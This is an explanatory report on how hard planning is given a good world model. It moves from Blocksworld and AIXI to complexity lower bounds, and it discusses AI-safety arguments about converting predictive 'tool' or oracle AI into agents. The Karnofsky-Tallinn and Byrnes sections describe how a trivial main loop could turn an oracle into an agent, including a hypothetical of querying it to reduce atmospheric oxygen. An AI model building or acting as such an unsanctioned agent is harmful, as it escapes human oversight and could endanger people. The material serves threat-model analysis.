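# Whether planning is cheap once a good world model exists

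## World models, planners and what "cheap" means

Acting well requires foreseeing what would follow from each available action and picking a good one. Researchers in artificial intelligence often build separate parts for these two abilities. A *world model* takes a situation and an action and returns the situation or observation that would follow. A *planner* uses such a model to find actions that reach a goal or score highly. In route-finding software, the model is a road map with travel times, and the planner is a procedure for finding a short route. In a chess program, the model is the rules of chess, and the planner is a procedure for looking ahead. Since at least 2011, people who worry about advanced AI have disagreed about how much is left to build once the world model is very good.

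### The parts, in a world of blocks

Blocksworld is a toy problem that planning researchers have used for decades, and PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, still uses it. It consists of a table, some blocks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a held block on another block, and unstack a block from the one below it. It can only grasp a block with nothing on top.

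A planning problem has three blocks, with C on A and B beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

The standard notation for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One of the four actions looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
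  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The hand can stack x on y only if it is holding x and nothing stands on y. Afterwards x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty, and y is no longer clear. Three more definitions of about this length complete the world model. The model is exact, and it is *declarative*, which means anyone can read its rules. A *black-box simulator* gives the same answers but hides the rules, so one can only run it. Classical planners, the conventional programs that read PDDL and look for a valid plan, need a declarative model.

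The simplest way to plan is *search*, which means trying out many action sequences in the model and comparing where they end. This requires choosing how many steps ahead to look (the *horizon*) and how to score a state that falls short of the goal. A *value function* scores a state by estimating how much reward the system can still gain from it. If each action earns a reward of minus one, the exact value of the starting position above is minus six. With an exact value function, looking one step ahead is enough. With a poor one, the planner has to look further ahead. Suppose a planner with a perfect model looks two actions ahead, carries out the best pair, and looks again, scoring states by how many of the two goal conditions hold. From the start it will pick up B and stack it on C, because no other pair of actions satisfies a condition. But C still stands on A. The finished tower is now eight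 actions away, every route to it begins by taking B off again, and the planner keeps lifting B and putting it back.

A *policy* maps a situation directly to an action, without looking ahead. One very short policy for Blocksworld is to take every tower apart, then build the goal from the bottom up. This works for any number of blocks, though it wastes moves whenever part of a tower was already right.

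Finally, a *predictor* gives probabilities for what will come next, without necessarily taking an action as input. For example, a predictor trained on video of a skilled operator at the table would mix forecasts of how the blocks behave with guesses about what the operator will do. It can serve as a world model only if the user can fix the action and predict just the result. Because it has also learned the operator's habits, sampling from it yields a passable, if unintended, policy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make this point about language models in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In their view, a model trained only to predict human text has no goal, but if the prompt contains a goal, the output is roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

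### "Probably though not definitely"

The emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contain an early and unusually explicit statement of the idea that adding a planner to a good world model takes almost no extra effort. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were arguing about whether the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence did useful work. The institute worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and Tallinn gave it money.

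Karnofsky thought that a computer able to calculate the results of different actions could simply report them. On 13 May he sketched a two-line program that calls a prediction function on the data and a hypothetical action, then prints the result. In the terms above, this program is only a world model. That day and again two days later, Tallinn called such a system inherently unstable because someone could connect a "trivial" master program to it. His example was a program that keeps querying the oracle for the best packets to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen.

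By 18 May Karnofsky had expanded the sketch and was comparing his system to Google Maps. The code looped through all possible actions, predicted the outcome of each, scored it against what the user wanted, and reported the best one. He thought only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. A week later Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn this system into an agent by adding a "main loop" that used the predictor to maximise an explicit utility function. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely."

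He wrote that he doubted it because a program that can only send packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. That reason has nothing to do with planning. Neither man treated finding the best action as an obstacle, and I think the code explains why that obstacle was easy to miss.

 

The planner was already in the program, as a few lines that run through a list of all possible actions, and Karnofsky took the list as given. In Blocksworld, with ten blocks standing on the table, the hand has ten blocks to pick up and then ten places to put the one it holds, which makes a hundred sequences of two actions. If the choice stayed that wide, there would be 10^20 plans of twenty actions. Outside toy worlds the list has no obvious end. (AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent, contains a loop of much the same shape.)

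Real route planners do not try every route. They can use methods such as A* search, which explores roads in order of the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, and so leaves most of the map unexplored. The estimate acts as a value function. Straight-line distance works well enough as the estimate for roads, but it is far less clear what estimate would work for curing a disease.

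Karnofsky later described tools and agents as two-step programs, in a passage that Gwern (2016) quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The tool then displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. On this account, turning a tool into an agent takes almost no work, since it only replaces a display command with an execute command. But if planning is demanding, the demanding part is the calculation, which both programs share. It is harder to estimate what it takes to get from a program that predicts the result of a given action to one that finds the best action, a step Karnofsky took between 13 and 18 May.

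### A barrier of unknown height

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, guessed that there would be some barrier to turning an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, into an agent. He argued that if humanity wants to forbid AI systems that act on the world with no human in the loop, it helps if turning a permitted system into a forbidden one takes some technical work. A rogue employee could easily remove the restraints from an agent, but turning an oracle into an agent would take more work. Byrnes thought this was "probably not that high a barrier", and he allowed that there might be none at all, depending on how people construct oracles and control access to them.

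Byrnes marked the post as low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that it has errors and does not reflect his current thinking, so it is a clear statement of a position but not much evidence for it. The post also doesn't specify which questions the oracle can answer. An oracle that can answer "what should I do to get X?" already contains a planner, so the barrier is mostly access. If it can only answer "what happens if I do Y?", somebody still has to build the planner.

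People who speak of a *planning overhang* assume that planning is easy once a good world model exists. The term is an analogy with "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that builds up before anyone has the software to exploit it. In the older picture of AI risk, the first agents would be clumsy, and people would have a while to learn from their failures. If systems that forecast and plan on request come first, even a crude agent can query them, and the clumsy period may be short or may never happen. One proposed remedy, though an uncomfortable one, is to build agents sooner, while the tools they could borrow are still weak. For systems that only forecast, the strength of the argument depends on how hard it is to build and run a planner, because an agent that cannot search well gets limited use from even an accurate forecaster.

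Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which is split into two parts. The first is a "world model", in a broader sense than the one defined above. It generates causal theories that might explain the data, and gives each a weight that rises with its fit to the data and falls exponentially with its length. The second is an "inference machine", a neural network that answers questions with probabilities by averaging over the theories. Neither part pursues a goal, but they acknowledge that a user could plan with the system by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, executing the answers with external software, and feeding the new observations back in. As a defence, they propose a second copy of the system that screens questions and answers for harm, together with security measures and law.

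In the same work, Bengio and colleagues also argue that planning takes a lot of computation. They claim that describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but optimal play is computationally infeasible, and strong play takes comparatively large networks. The equations of physics are short, but using them to make exact predictions about molecules is intractable. Bengio and colleagues suspect that the pattern is general and "probably has an explanation", which they do not supply. This argument is consistent with the claim that wrapping a finished inference machine in an agent takes little work, because most of the work of planning has already gone into making the machine answer planning questions well.

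This matters for safety because one way to limit a powerful AI system is to build the predictor and leave the planner out. If adding a planner takes a lot of work or compute, leaving it out causes real delay, even for someone who steals the model. If adding one takes little, the protection depends on who can query the model and on what terms. Some people will want to add one. Gwern argues that users mostly want a system to do a task, not advise them on how to do it, and that human approval slows everything down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, for example, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed.

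### Four costs

People use "cheap" for at least four different things here. One is the amount of code a planner needs, which is usually the smallest requirement of the four. Karnofsky's loop has a handful of lines, and a program that finds shortest plans in Blocksworld by brute-force search fits on a page. Tallinn's main loop is trivial in this sense.

Adding blocks can greatly increase the computation needed for each decision, even though the four rules stay the same. With the hand empty, three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements and ten blocks in almost 59 million. A brute-force search that easily handles three blocks may have to examine a large part of the ten-block arrangements each time someone sets a new goal.

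Computation during training can replace some of the search at run time. Developers run the world model many times and train a policy or a value function on the results, and the trained system can then act with little or no search. Bengio and colleagues plan something similar for their inference machine. Its training would replace most of the calculation that each query would otherwise need, though they allow for extra computation at run time on hard questions. They point to AlphaGo, the Go program that surpassed human players by learning from games it generated with the rules. A network like that can propose a move instantly, but only because of the computation already done in training.

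Planning can also take research time, because somebody has to find a good method. Programmers had the exact rules of Go from the beginning, but nearly half a century passed between the first Go programs and AlphaGo's victory over a leading professional in 2016. Faster computers account for part of that wait, so it is not a clean measure of research time. The take-apart-and-rebuild policy for Blocksworld needs almost no code, and no training or search, but somebody had to notice it. Once a method is public, others can use it without repeating the research, but each new user still has to supply the computation. A barrier made of research time therefore lasts until somebody publishes the method, while a barrier made of computation may stop a lone thief but do little against a government.

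### Two senses of "good"

A learned model can be good in the sense that it is accurate on situations like those in its training data, or in the stronger sense that it is also accurate for actions nobody has tried. Suppose someone trains a Blocksworld model on records of a careful operator who never tried to lift a block with another on top. The model might predict every new record from that operator correctly and still predict, wrongly, that the hand can pull A out from under C. If the goal is to put A on B, the shortest plan that works has four actions. The faulty model allows a two-action plan, picking up A and stacking it on B, and a planner looking for the shortest plan will choose it.

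Search systematically favours plans that score well in the model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong. Bengio and colleagues use the term "false treasures" for rewards that exist in the model but not in reality. They hope to avoid them by weighing many theories instead of relying on one confident theory, but they say researchers had tried the relevant methods only on small, domain-specific theories.

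The PDDL description of Blocksworld and the rules of Go are good in both senses because they give the right answer for any legal action, however unusual. Learned models aren't guaranteed to do so, and the usual test, which compares their predictions with fresh data from the same source, shows only whether they are good in the weaker sense. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model, could at least try unusual moves and get data on the results. A predictor trained on a fixed archive of text or video can't do this, so a planner that works well with the rules of Go may do much worse with such a predictor, even one with an excellent test score.

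## Idealised agents that separate prediction from planning

Pairing a planner with the best predictor mathematically possible is one way to find out what the planner adds. Hutter (2003) defined such an agent, AIXI, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It learns about an unknown environment by weighing every computer program that could be producing its experience, and it chooses actions by exhaustive search. Nobody can run AIXI, but its formula separates prediction from planning, so we can ask how much computation each requires.

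### AIXI's formula

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, which together make up a *percept*. If the plan runs until cycle $T$, AIXI picks

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_T}\sum_{o_T r_T}\,[\,r_t+\cdots+r_T\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_T)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_Tr_T}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum is the world model. $U$ is a general-purpose computer, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The sum includes only programs that, given all the actions, print exactly the percepts AIXI has received so far, followed by the imagined future ones. Each such program adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so ten extra bits cut a program's weight about a thousandfold. AIXI learns by dropping the programs that fail to match the latest percept.

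*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a proof that this predictor's total expected squared error, over any number of cycles, is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment. For an environment that takes a thousand bits to describe, the total is less than 700, even if AIXI runs forever. But the bound applies only to the actions AIXI takes, so its forecasts for actions it has never tried could still be badly wrong.

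Everything to the left of the last sum is the planner. It alternates between choosing the best action (the "max") and averaging over the percepts that might follow (the sum, weighted by the world model). Tiger, a standard test problem, shows why the two have to alternate. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The reward is 10 for opening the gold door, -100 for opening the tiger's door and -1 for listening, which indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door at once is worth -45 on average, and opening one after a single listen is worth -6.5. A planner that looks three actions ahead listens twice, opens a door if the two reports agree, and listens again if they don't, which is worth about +2.7. The fixed list "listen, listen, open the left door" is worth -47, because it ignores what the agent hears.

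As a program, the planner is hardly longer than Karnofsky's loop:

```
value(history, steps):
    if steps = 0: return 0
    for each action a:
        score[a] = sum, over every percept (o, r), of
            P(o, r | history, a) * (r + value(history + a, o, r, steps - 1))
    return the highest score
```

The last part of the sum takes the most computation, because there the program calls itself once for every combination of action and percept. With $|A|$ actions, $|X|$ percepts and a horizon of $m$ steps, the work grows as $(|A|\times|X|)^m$. For example, a robot on a four-by-four grid might have four moves and two possible percepts, because it always sees the same thing and gets a reward of 0 or 1. That makes eight combinations per step, so planning twelve steps ahead means evaluating about 69 billion full-length sequences. At a million sequences a second, choosing a single move would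 take 19 hours. Planning twenty steps ahead would take more than 36,000 years.

### Computation without limit

Hutter starts by assuming unlimited computing power. He points out that this makes playing chess optimally trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has precisely defined the problem. He proposes AIXI as such a definition. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) similarly claims that the theory reduces the conceptual problems of AI to "pure computational questions", whose answers determine whether planning takes little computation.

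AIXI can't show that planning is easy once prediction is solved, because it assumes unlimited computation for both. The predictor needs more computation than the planner. It sums over infinitely many programs, and no computer can evaluate that sum exactly. Given such a predictor, the planner would need to call it only a finite number of times. Planning is easier in that narrow sense, but the number of calls can still be far too large for any real machine.

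Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, that a computer could run in principle. In each cycle it runs every program up to $l$ bits long for at most $t$ steps, then takes the action of the program with the best proven guarantee about its own future reward. This takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$. For programs of 300 bits, about the length of a short sentence, the factor $2^l$ is around 10^90. Each program is a whole agent that may predict and plan by any method, so the bound doesn't show how much of the computation is needed for planning alone.

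### An approximation that runs

Veness and colleagues built a working agent by replacing each half of AIXI with a practical approximation. Their predictor uses the most recent 32 to 96 bits of history, depending on the task, to predict the next percept bit by bit. It averages over a huge family of decision trees, giving simpler trees more weight. Computing that average directly would take time that grows as $2^{2^D}$ for a history of $D$ bits, but an existing algorithm, context tree weighting, does it in time proportional to $D$.

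The planner is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It samples possible futures from the model, tries actions more often if they have done well, and averages the rewards. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge to those of the exhaustive planner. On the four-by-four grid it needed 500 samples of up to twelve steps each, or about 6,000 predicted steps, compared with tens of billions for the exhaustive planner.

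They tested the agent on nine small problems. It started each one without knowing the rules, and on eight of them it came close to optimal play. These are the resources it needed on an eight-core workstation:

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per move | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
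| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| Four-by-four grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

A problem that is hard to learn may be easy to plan in. Kuhn poker needed by far the most experience to learn but tied for the shortest search. The two Tiger problems needed a hundred times as many samples per move as poker.

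Veness and colleagues also tested the learned model with a simpler planner that built no search tree. It scored each available action by averaging over futures in which every later action was random. This planner matched tree search to two decimal places on three of the eight problems and did slightly worse on four. They attributed these results to their choice of problems, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

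On Extended Tiger, the simpler planner earned -0.97 per cycle, while tree search earned 3.97. In this task the agent starts in a chair, can locate the tiger only by listening while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door. Finding the gold earns 30. In plain Tiger, comparing immediate rewards is enough, because opening a door beats listening once the agent is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. In Extended Tiger, standing up earns nothing by itself and opening a random door afterwards earns -35 on average, so the simpler planner gives standing up a low value. Each listen earns -1, so the simpler planner's score suggests that the agent spent nearly all its time in the chair. Its model was good enough to earn 3.97 with tree search, and it lacked only a planner that could look past the next action.

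The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the player sees only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight. The game has about 10^60 states, and Veness and colleagues thought planning would be difficult even with the true rules. Their agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with more experience and with more search.

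AIXI can work out when an experiment is worth doing, because the futures it considers include what it would learn along the way. This takes a long horizon, and Veness and colleagues call the full calculation intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small. Their agent instead explored by acting at random, at least 90 per cent of the time at the start of training. So even on toy problems, getting a good model depended partly on replacing planned exploration with a method that needs less computation.

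### Self-AIXI

In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a second predictor on the planner's own choices and used it, instead of random actions, to fill in the later part of each sampled future. This improved performance significantly. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues developed a related idea into a complete theoretical agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). They call pure planning wasteful because the planner discards its results after every new observation and starts again. Self-AIXI stores the results by learning to predict its own behaviour.

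It has two mixtures. One, written $\xi$, is a weighted mixture of possible environments, as in AIXI. The other, $\zeta$, is a weighted mixture of policies, which Self-AIXI updates by watching its own actions just as it updates $\xi$ by watching its percepts. After a history $h$ it chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it can expect in environment $\xi$ if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The formula has a single "max" where AIXI has one for every step of the plan. Self-AIXI asks which action would be best now if it then carried on as usual. The chosen action becomes new data about what "as usual" means, so the next small improvement starts from a slightly better policy.

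Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Along the histories Self-AIXI produces, the expected gap between the best value achievable under $\xi$ and the value Self-AIXI achieves shrinks to zero over time. They give no bound on how long this takes. Under a further condition on how well $\xi$ predicts the results of AIXI's policy, the same holds for rewards in the true environment.

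The main proof requires the true environment to be among those in $\xi$, a familiar assumption. It also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among those in $\zeta$, which is awkward because that policy is defined in terms of $\zeta$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this second requirement crucial to the result. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent can meet it with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that lets programs query their own behaviour without contradiction. A computer can approximate the resulting agent ever more closely, but it can't compute how close the approximation is.

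The remaining assumption is that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, after departing from its habits for one step, it must not fall much further short of the best possible play than it does when it keeps to them. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases, but they haven't proved it. In Extended Tiger, it could fail if Self-AIXI has always stayed in the chair and $\zeta$ gives most of its weight to policies that open doors at random after standing up. Self-AIXI would then predict a terrible outcome from standing up, as the simpler planner did, and while it stayed seated it would collect no data to correct that prediction.

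In small experiments with context trees and Monte Carlo tree search, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied with it in two. This suggests that learning can replace much of the search. But Catt and colleagues acknowledge that the full Self-AIXI is no more practical than AIXI, and it has to learn to act well through long experience of acting. Someone who steals a finished world model therefore gets the environment model $\xi$ without a well-trained model of the agent's own policy, $\zeta$.

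### From a competent agent back to its model

All of these agents start with a world model and derive actions from it. Conversely, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can recover a world model from its choices.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, where the rules stay fixed and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is a policy that takes a goal as input. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and can include alternatives. The theorem assumes that for every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. It makes no assumption about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

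One can recover the agent's world model from its choices between bets. In Blocksworld, for example, the hand might sometimes drop the block it is stacking. The agent has to attempt the same stacking move ten times, and it may aim for either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$. Its actions reveal which goal it has chosen. If the move works 80 per cent of the time, a perfect agent will aim for more than $r$ successes when $r$ is 7 or less, and for at most $r$ when $r$ is 8 or more. The switching point therefore gives an estimate of the probability, and longer series of attempts make the estimate more precise. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the whole world model.

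If the true probability of an outcome is $P$, the error in the recovered value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When the true probability is 0.5, goals have 101 steps and $\delta$ is 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.075. An agent that fails often can still reveal an accurate model if it handles long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

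An experiment tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents violated the theorem's assumption because they failed completely on some goals of every length. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the longest goal length at which an agent's average failure rate stayed low. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

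Richens and colleagues prove that a competent policy contains all the information in a world model, so nobody can build a general agent without learning how the world behaves. Their theorem doesn't establish how much computation planning takes, where planning means going from a model and a goal to a policy. Planning can be far harder than recovering a model from a policy, just as factoring the product of two large primes is far harder than multiplying them. Richens and colleagues allow that an agent could learn an accurate model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. They also argue that training a general agent can't be easier than learning how its world works, and may be much harder.

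## Proved limits on planning with a perfect model, and how planners get round them

A lock might take twenty digits in a row and open only if all twenty are right. Its world model is a perfect black-box simulator, which takes any twenty digits and returns "open" or "shut". There are 10^20 possible sequences, and each failure rules out only one. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

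A planner with a readable model of the same lock can find the combination in twenty look-ups. Suppose the model's rules have the form "if the first two pins are up, the digit 7 raises the third". The planner can start from the goal and work backwards. The lock opens when the twentieth pin is up, only one digit raises that pin, and that digit works only when the nineteenth is up. The planner then looks up the nineteenth pin, and so on back to the first.

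Even without readable rules, the planner could find the code in at most 200 tries if the black box returned the position of the pins after each digit. It would try the ten digits one at a time and keep the one that raised a pin.

In another version of the lock, even the full rules seem useless. This lock runs the digits through a cryptographic hash, a short program that scrambles its input into a string of fixed length, and opens if the result matches a stored string. Anyone can read the program and the stored string. Predicting whether a given sequence will open the lock takes about a microsecond, but nobody knows a way to find the right sequence that is much faster than trying them all. Specialised hardware could try 10^20 sequences, but no computer could search every combination of 80 digits.

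Cryptographers believe that no shortcut exists because many people have looked for one and failed, but they have not proved it. A proof that functions of this kind exist would settle the most famous open question in computer science, whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P versus NP). If the cryptographers are right, no planner can run quickly on every world model, however accurate and readable the model is.

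### Written rules in the worst case

STRIPS is a planning formalism from 1971 that strongly influenced PDDL. In its simplest version, a state is a finite list of conditions, each true or false, and an action is defined by the conditions it requires and the conditions it changes. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem.

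The proof turns a computer into a planning problem. A step of the computer's operation, such as "in mode 3, if memory cell 12 holds a 1, write a 0 and go to mode 5", has the form of a STRIPS action. The number of actions grows only with the number of such steps times the number of memory cells. A plan then exists exactly when the computation reaches a certain result. A planner that was fast on every STRIPS problem could therefore quickly answer any question that a computer can answer within the same memory.

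In the other half of the proof, Bylander shows that moderate memory is enough. To check whether a plan of up to $N$ steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every state as the halfway point and run the same check on each half. With $n$ conditions there are at most $2^n$ states, so the halving ends after about $n$ rounds. The program never has to store more than about $n$ states at once, although it may run for an extremely long time.

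The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if the actions are simplified so that each needs only two conditions and changes only two. By comparison, the stacking action in Blocksworld needs two and changes five. Bylander also points out that the results hold whether the planner gets written rules or only a function that returns the result of each action. Written rules can make planning much easier, as they do with the pin lock, but they aren't guaranteed to.

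Planning is easy in some restricted cases, such as when actions have no preconditions, or when each action changes only one condition and never requires a condition to be false. A slightly modified Blocksworld fits the second case. Bylander found these results "not encouraging" for planners meant to work in any domain, though he accepted heuristic methods that solve most cases quickly and fail on some.

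### Any plan or the shortest plan

Blocksworld is easy unless the plan must be as short as possible. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, count carrying a block from one place to another as one move. The take-apart-and-rebuild policy needs at most two moves per block, and a program can write out its plan almost as fast as it can read the problem. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose answers can be checked quickly.

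The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to be moved to the table first, which adds a move. With a single deadlock, it doesn't matter which block is moved to the table. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one well-chosen block there can break several at once, and finding the smallest set of blocks to move is as hard as a well-known NP-complete problem about breaking all the loops in a network.

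When there are no deadlocks, a planner can find a shortest plan by moving each block to its final place as soon as it can go there directly. The three-block problem at the start of this report has no deadlock, and this rule solves it in three moves (C to the table, B onto C, A onto B), which correspond to the six hand actions of the shortest plan. If the planner picks a move arbitrarily at each deadlock, its plan is still at most twice as long as the shortest. In practice, the plans are usually better than that bound. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, wrote programs of this kind that handle ten thousand blocks in a second, with an average plan length well below twice the optimum.

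A working agent built on a world model rarely needs the shortest plan, so the NP-hardness of finding one in Blocksworld is not much of a barrier. However, *On the Complexity of Planning* notes that in some domains finding any plan is just as hard as finding the best one, so accepting a longer plan there doesn't make planning easier.

The fast Blocksworld programs also contain some of their programmers' knowledge about blocks. *Blocks World Revisited (2001)* separates the best programs written for Blocksworld from general planners, and identifies the structure a general planner would have to exploit to do well. A general planner gets only the four rules and has to find that structure itself.

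### What a simulator alone can give

Many world models come only as simulators. For these, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) proved an encouraging result and a discouraging one in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Older planning methods for these processes compute a value for every state, so they take longer as the number of states grows and can't run at all if there are infinitely many.

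Sparse sampling looks only at the neighbourhood of the current state. It tries each of the $k$ available actions $C$ times in the simulator, does the same from every state that results, and continues to a depth of $H$ steps. Then it works back to the start, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state. AIXI's planner has to branch on every percept that could follow an action. Sparse sampling branches on only $C$ of them, and Kearns and colleagues prove that a suitable $C$ doesn't depend on how many states there are. The running time is of order

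$$(kC)^H$$

and a world with infinitely many states takes no longer than a small one.

The exponent makes the running time impractical. Suppose a world has two actions, each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the policy may lose at most a tenth of the highest possible total. The formulas in the proof then require 79 steps of look-ahead and about 10^870 calls to the simulator. Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to its square root, or about 10^435. If every action has a fixed result, one sample of each is enough, but 79 levels of two choices still make 6 × 10^23 sequences.

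Better algorithms can improve on these figures, but they can't remove the exponential growth. Kearns and colleagues show this with a world shaped like a binary tree, with one reward hidden at a random leaf. This is the combination lock with two choices per step instead of ten. Every simulator call returns zero until the planner finds the right leaf, so any planner that is guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible needs a number of calls that grows as $2^H$.

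The lower bound doesn't apply to a planner that starts with a good value function, so the difficulty of planning depends on how hard it is to get one.

### Knowing the form of the answer

Suppose the planner doesn't have the value function but knows a simple formula for it. For every state $s$ and action $a$ it can look up $d$ numbers, called features. In Blocksworld they might include the number of blocks out of place and the height of the tallest tower. The planner also has a promise that the best achievable total reward after taking $a$ in $s$ is a weighted sum of those features,

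$$q^{*}(s,a)=\theta_1\varphi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_d\varphi_d(s,a),$$

with the same unknown weights $\theta$ everywhere. Once it has found the $d$ weights it can act perfectly without looking ahead. Researchers had hoped that a number of simulator calls polynomial in $d$ and $H$ would always be enough.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that it isn't. In the worst case a planner needs at least

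$$\min\left(e^{\Omega(d)},\,\Omega(2^{H})\right)$$

calls, where $\Omega$ hides constant factors. Their proof uses a world with a huge number of actions, one of which is best in every state. The feature vectors of different actions are almost at right angles to each other, so trying one action gives almost no information about the rest. The planner can find the best action by luck, or it can play to the last step, where the other actions pay random rewards whose averages carry a trace of the answer. That trace shrinks exponentially as the horizon gets longer, and the planner needs a vast number of samples to pick it out of the noise.

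How much this limit matters in practice depends on the constants. Working through the proof with 1,281 features gives about 22,000 actions and a guaranteed minimum of only about 1,500 calls. With 6,401 features and a long enough horizon, the minimum is above 10^20 calls.

This limit depends on randomness. If rewards and the outcomes of actions are both deterministic, a known algorithm needs only a polynomial number of calls. Each time it tries a sequence of actions and gets a result that it did not predict, it rules out one dimension of possible weights, so it has nothing left to learn after at most $d$ such results.

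Planning can require exponentially many calls to the model even without a huge number of actions. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) proved an exponential lower bound that applies once the number of actions reaches roughly $\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/2})$, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the number of steps. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, that is ten actions. They also proved that polynomially many calls suffice in several settings when the number of actions $A$ is fixed, but the bound is a polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$, where $\delta$ is the loss the user will accept. With 100 features, 20 steps, four actions and an accepted loss of 0.1, that expression is 1.6 × 10^17.

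Small changes in what the planner knows can determine whether it needs polynomially or exponentially many calls to the model. If the planner has all the features in advance, and the values of both states and actions are weighted sums of features in every state, polynomially many calls are enough for any number of actions. If the weighted-sum condition is guaranteed only for states that can actually occur, the exponential bound returns. Weisz and his co-authors explain that knowing which states can occur is itself information that is hard to obtain. In robotics, for instance, the set of reachable positions can have a complicated shape.

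### Guidance from the rules themselves

All these theorems are about the hardest problem in a class, and people don't usually pick their problems to be as hard as possible. Modern classical planners are built on the assumption that a typical problem has some structure that a program can find by analyzing the rules.

The best-known method is the *delete relaxation*. The planner copies the PDDL rules, removes every effect marked "not" (these make facts false), and solves the easier problem that results. Facts now stay true once they become true, so no action is needed twice and no action can block a later one. Bylander classes this kind of problem as easy. If actions need only positive conditions and never delete anything, finding out whether a plan exists takes polynomial time. Finding the shortest such plan is still NP-complete, so planners usually settle for a reasonably short one and use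 its length to estimate the distance to the real goal.

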